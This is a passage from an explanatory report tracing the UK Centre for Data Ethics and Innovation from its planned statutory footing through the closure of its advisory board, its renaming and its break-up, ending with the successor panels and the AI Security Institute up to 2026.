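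The government moved most questions about adverts into a separate programme, and DCMS's *Online Advertising Programme consultation* sought opinions on it in 2022. On archives, the government only welcomed what some platforms had already done for political adverts and encouraged them to publish more. The CDEI had explained that this was not enough because platforms defined "political" differently and said too little about whom advertisers had targeted, so outsiders could not compare them. The government's response did not mention archives for jobs, credit, housing or age-restricted products.

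Users gained less than the CDEI had hoped. The government promised a code to make the most powerful technology firms present choices clearly. The code resembled the CMA's proposed duty but would apply to fewer companies. The government promised only to consider how data intermediaries might help.

Researcher access advanced further, but slowly. In 2021 the government committed only to having Ofcom report on the subject. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed ministers to create an access scheme but did not require them to, according to Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*. Ofcom published that report in July 2025 with proposals for improving access, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *The UK's Ofcom Releases a Roadmap to Advance Researcher Access*.

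Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association for technology companies, warned in *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* that the scheme's scope could be very broad and that the EU had struggled to put similar rules into practice. The CDEI's plan would have partly addressed these concerns by requiring approval for each project, but ministers have not yet decided what limits a British scheme would have.

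In June 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026) found "little visible progress" since the Act and Ofcom's report. The government still called data access a priority but had not published a plan. According to Smart Data Research UK (2026), the taskforce's final report in September concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers to studying children's wellbeing, misinformation and other effects of social media.

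## How did the CDEI's role, board and name change?

The government planned from the start to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, so that ministers alone could not abolish or redirect it. It dropped the plan in September 2021 and made the CDEI responsible for putting the government's own data and AI policy into practice. The advisory board closed two years later. The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 and lasted until January 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) split its work among three teams.

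### The plan for an Act

Roger Taylor, the first chair, explained the plan for a statutory footing to MPs on 5 February 2019. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019), the board was then a committee inside DCMS. The government had promised the change "at the earliest possible opportunity", and Taylor hoped for progress early in 2020.

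An Act could have given the CDEI powers as well as protection. The MP Darren Jones, who had failed to get the CDEI written into the Data Protection Bill, asked what it could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said it could only make the refusal known. He thought a power to request information would be the natural first addition, but wanted to test the advisory model before asking for more.

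Taylor supported a statutory footing for the CDEI but did not think it needed one to be independent. He told the committee that it would not make "the blindest bit of difference" because the board would act independently anyway. The board signed off the programme of work the CDEI proposed to the Secretary of State, and Taylor agreed that he would call out ministers who failed to act on a recommendation. But he acknowledged that, until there was an Act, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. Members served fixed terms and ministers chose their replacements, so this protection would last only as long as those members stayed on the board.

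Funding was another weak point. The CDEI had £2.5 million for the coming year, and Taylor said the board would be nervous if future funding were tied to specific projects.

During 2019 the board pressed DCMS for an early Act and, until one came, for faster replies to its recommendations.

### The board's case for independence

By May 2020 there was still no Act, and the CDEI was preparing a bid for the autumn Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. According to the minutes for 27 May, the board discussed how to show that the CDEI could contribute to national priorities, such as economic recovery from the pandemic and leaving the EU. It also discussed the balance between independence and closeness to government. The two subjects were connected, because a body that seeks money from ministers by promising to help with their priorities is less free to criticise them.

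On 24 September 2020 the board agreed that the CDEI should "continue to pursue independence of Government in the medium term", according to the CDEI's minutes. It also wanted the CDEI to make more use of its existing freedom to choose partners and set the terms of working with them. Weller attended, but the minutes record only the board's collective agreement.

Ministers were by then consulting on a National Data Strategy, which included proposals for the CDEI's future. DCMS officials discussed the strategy with the board that November. According to the CDEI's minutes, the board pointed out that the strategy generally left out ethics and advised the officials to give ethics a specific role. Staff told the same meeting that DCMS would work with the CDEI and a consultancy to clarify the CDEI's purpose.

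The consultants presented their early findings on 27 January 2021. They noted that the strategy would move the CDEI towards working in partnerships and carrying out policy, and suggested it would have more impact if it covered fewer topics. Staff reported that stakeholders had praised the CDEI's work in a survey, which also found some uncertainty about its status. According to the CDEI's minutes, the unnamed members who argued for a statutory body said it would bring permanence and authority.

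However, the decision was up to DCMS. The board discussed sending the department a collective view alongside the consultants' recommendations, but the minutes do not show whether it did.

### The decision of September 2021

DCMS announced the outcome on 10 September 2021 in a written statement, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. The CDEI's primary role would now be "operationalising" the government's data and AI policy by working with organisations to put ideas such as transparency into practice. The government considered an expert committee adequate for this and did not plan to put the CDEI on a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would also not have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

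The government said an internal review had shown a need for more active support for responsible innovation. Its reasoning is consistent, because a team that carries out a department's policy needs less legal protection from that department than a body that judges the policy. But the government named nobody else to judge the policy. Parliament also lost a source of information, since Taylor had told MPs in 2019 that the CDEI would publish an annual account of how far ministers had taken up its recommendations.

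The advisory board's terms of reference gave it much less control over the CDEI than the first board had.

| | First board, 2018–21 | Advisory board, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | Signed it off before the Secretary of State agreed it | Advised on priorities |
| Budget | Staff sought its approval for how to use an underspend | Not responsible for spending |
| Reports | Approved them for publication | Offered expertise, with no final sign-off |
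| Parliament | Expected to produce a report that ministers would lay before Parliament | No separate reporting |

The Secretary of State approved the CDEI's terms of reference and appointed its members. Under those terms, a dispute that members and staff could not settle went to a senior DCMS official, and the Secretary of State could step in if necessary. Members who thought the CDEI was making a mistake could therefore appeal only to the department whose policy it was carrying out.

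### AI assurance, data access and the white paper

The CDEI organised its new work into three programmes: AI assurance, responsible data access, and algorithmic transparency, which included the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

Assurance addresses a problem identified in the bias review, which found that employers were buying recruitment software whose fairness they could not easily check. Independent testers could examine the software for them, but only if there were enough skilled testers and they agreed on what to measure. According to the CDEI's minutes, staff told the advisory board in October 2021 that neither condition was met and that the CDEI was about to publish a "roadmap" for fixing this. Later projects included work on self-driving vehicles and, with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, guidance on using AI to hire people.

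The data programme promoted privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations train models on sensitive data while protecting the privacy of the people it describes. The CDEI and the US government launched prize challenges for these technologies. Dunn hoped that the CDEI would continue to work with large financial organisations such as SWIFT and BNY Mellon. Weller's paper *Blind Justice* uses a method of this kind, but the minutes do not link him to the prize challenges.

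Weller attended the advisory board meeting on 25 January 2022 where members discussed the prize. They praised it as innovative and wanted it to produce something of value outside the laboratory, according to the CDEI's minutes. At the same meeting, an official from the Office for AI, another government unit, presented plans for a white paper on how Britain should govern AI. CDEI staff explained which parts they were helping to shape, and members "spoke positively of the proposed options". The minutes do not list the options or record any objection to them. Members were more cautious about local services, warning that new technology can make inequality worse.

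By the autumn of 2023, after the CDEI had moved to DSIT, its staff were spending more time on AI safety. They were leading the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They were also helping with an international AI Safety Summit, due in November at Bletchley Park, and designing the Manchester Prize, an award of £1 million a year for ten years. At its final meeting, on 5 September, the advisory board worried that this work would leave too few people for algorithmic transparency, according to the CDEI's minutes.

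### Did ministers sack the advisory board?

The board closed on 9 September 2023, four days after that meeting. Weller is not listed for the meeting and had almost certainly left months earlier.

The news came out through the press. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had made no public announcement. Officials had marked the board's web page as closed without sending an email alert to subscribers. The article contrasted the board, which dealt with everyday uses of AI such as predicting welfare fraud, with the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government body with a £100 million budget that studied the dangers of the most advanced systems.

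Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that nobody had spoken to him beforehand. Another member, who was anonymous, had assumed the board would continue until officials said around August that it would not. DSIT replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and was now drawing on a wider group of experts across the department, without a formal board. It added that former members could still contribute.

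The record mostly supports DSIT on the fixed term, so "sacked" is too strong a word. Members had two-year terms, and the board closed one day short of two years after the statement announcing it. In January 2023, Dunn wrote that Lawrence would serve as interim chair until September. Lawrence opened the last meeting by noting that it was the last, so he probably meant that nobody had consulted him about the decision.

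The board did not have to close, however, because the terms of reference allowed a third year and ministers could have recruited new members. Lawrence had joined a few months after most of the others, so he served less than two years.

The closure probably mattered less for the CDEI's independence than the 2021 statement had, because the advisory board could not block anything. But it ended regular meetings at which outsiders questioned officials. The government had published summaries of these meetings. The anonymous member said officials planned to contact individual experts from a pool when a project needed them. The board's members had come through the formal public appointments process, and the anonymous member thought their varied backgrounds had helped to make the CDEI independent.

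A former senior CDEI official, explaining the decline to The Record, said staff had initially assumed that the CDEI would leave government or at least operate at arm's length from it. The official said that by the time the CDEI was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing".

### A new name, then three teams

The CDEI continued without a board. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit "to more accurately reflect its mission", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The department wanted the new name to highlight the unit's work on tools and techniques that help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

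The new name dropped the word "ethics". When later asked in Parliament how the two bodies differed, Ian Murray, a minister at DSIT, said that the remit had not changed with the name, although the CDEI's functions had evolved since 2018 (Murray 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). The larger change had come in 2021, and the new name reflected it.

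The unit had the equivalent of about 33 full-time staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year. In January 2025 DSIT divided them and their work among three of its teams. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained that this would put specialists closer to the people driving AI adoption. It also promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

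Ministers' answers to Parliament do not fully agree about what happened to the unit. In one, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, a minister said the unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate" and that its functions were not directly equivalent to those of the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs government websites and digital services. But Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, confirmed that the unit's public sector work had joined GDS. Both answers can be true only if GDS absorbed the work without keeping it as a separate function.

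### Where the work sits in 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT as well. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the departments that took over DSIT's main responsibilities but does not cover every team, so two of the destinations below are inferences.

| The unit's work | From January 2025, within DSIT | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency, privacy technology | GDS | GDS, now in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
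| AI assurance, Manchester Prize | AI Opportunities Unit | Probably the Cabinet Office, which took over AI strategy |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | Probably the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Some of the CDEI's work has thus returned to a department with the same name as the one that created it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*, the service has a Responsible Data and AI Team, whose plans for April 2026 included an interactive version of the government's ethics framework and new advice on buying AI.

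The new arrangement separates this team from the officials responsible for getting the public sector to use AI, who are now in the Cabinet Office. DSIT had broken up the CDEI's successor partly to bring such people together. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the wider reorganisation on similar grounds in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She pointed out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which contains GDS. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its adoption, since GDS had struggled to modernise public services when it was in the Cabinet Office.

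### Who advises ministers from outside?

The Government Digital Service (GDS) published the promised panel's terms in July 2025, and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, just over thirteen months after the promise. Jeni Tennison, a former head of the Open Data Institute, chairs it. The service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other members, drawn from universities, business, trade unions, local government and charities. They include Lawrence but not Weller.

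The panel has less formal standing than the CDEI's advisory board had. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) describes it as an informal group whose advice does not bind the government. Members are unpaid and give an hour or two a month. They can examine individual projects in detail, but departments do not have to submit them. The panel also has a narrower subject, since it advises on the government's own use of AI and not on its use by banks or employers.

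At its second meeting, the panel reviewed Gov Voice, a programme to test voice AI in government call centres, and discussed AI tutors for schools and the transparency of government tools, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). In the service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison called the panel a pilot and said it could not vouch that public bodies were using AI responsibly. Its first term runs until March 2027 and should end with a written report. The minister due to receive that report was in DSIT, and the government's July fact sheet does not mention the panel.

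DSIT had also launched a College of Experts on 18 June 2026, about five weeks before the government announced the department's break-up. The college resembles the pool that the former board member described in 2023. According to the University of Liverpool (2026), it has 71 specialists from universities, industry and research institutes, and covers science and technology in general.

The prime minister has his own advisers. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs a new AI Taskforce and reports to him directly. But the taskforce's job is to carry out the government's AI strategy, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, so Vallance is not an independent critic of that strategy. Jade Leung left the full-time post of prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026 and became security adviser to the taskforce.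 The government promised to appoint a successor, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### How the AI Security Institute differs

Leung is also vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in November 2023, two months after the CDEI's board closed. The institute is not a replacement for the CDEI. It says it researches what advanced AI can do, how it affects the world and how to reduce its risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute was testing the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

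The CDEI mostly studied how organisations used ordinary technology. A bank that uses a simple statistical model to refuse loans may discriminate against some customers, and this kind of discrimination was a central concern of the bias review. The institute would have little interest in the same model, because it has no dangerous capabilities to test.

The institute is larger and closer to the prime minister than the CDEI's successor was. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November 2026 Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

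Yet the institute lacks a power the CDEI also lacked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the next day, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.
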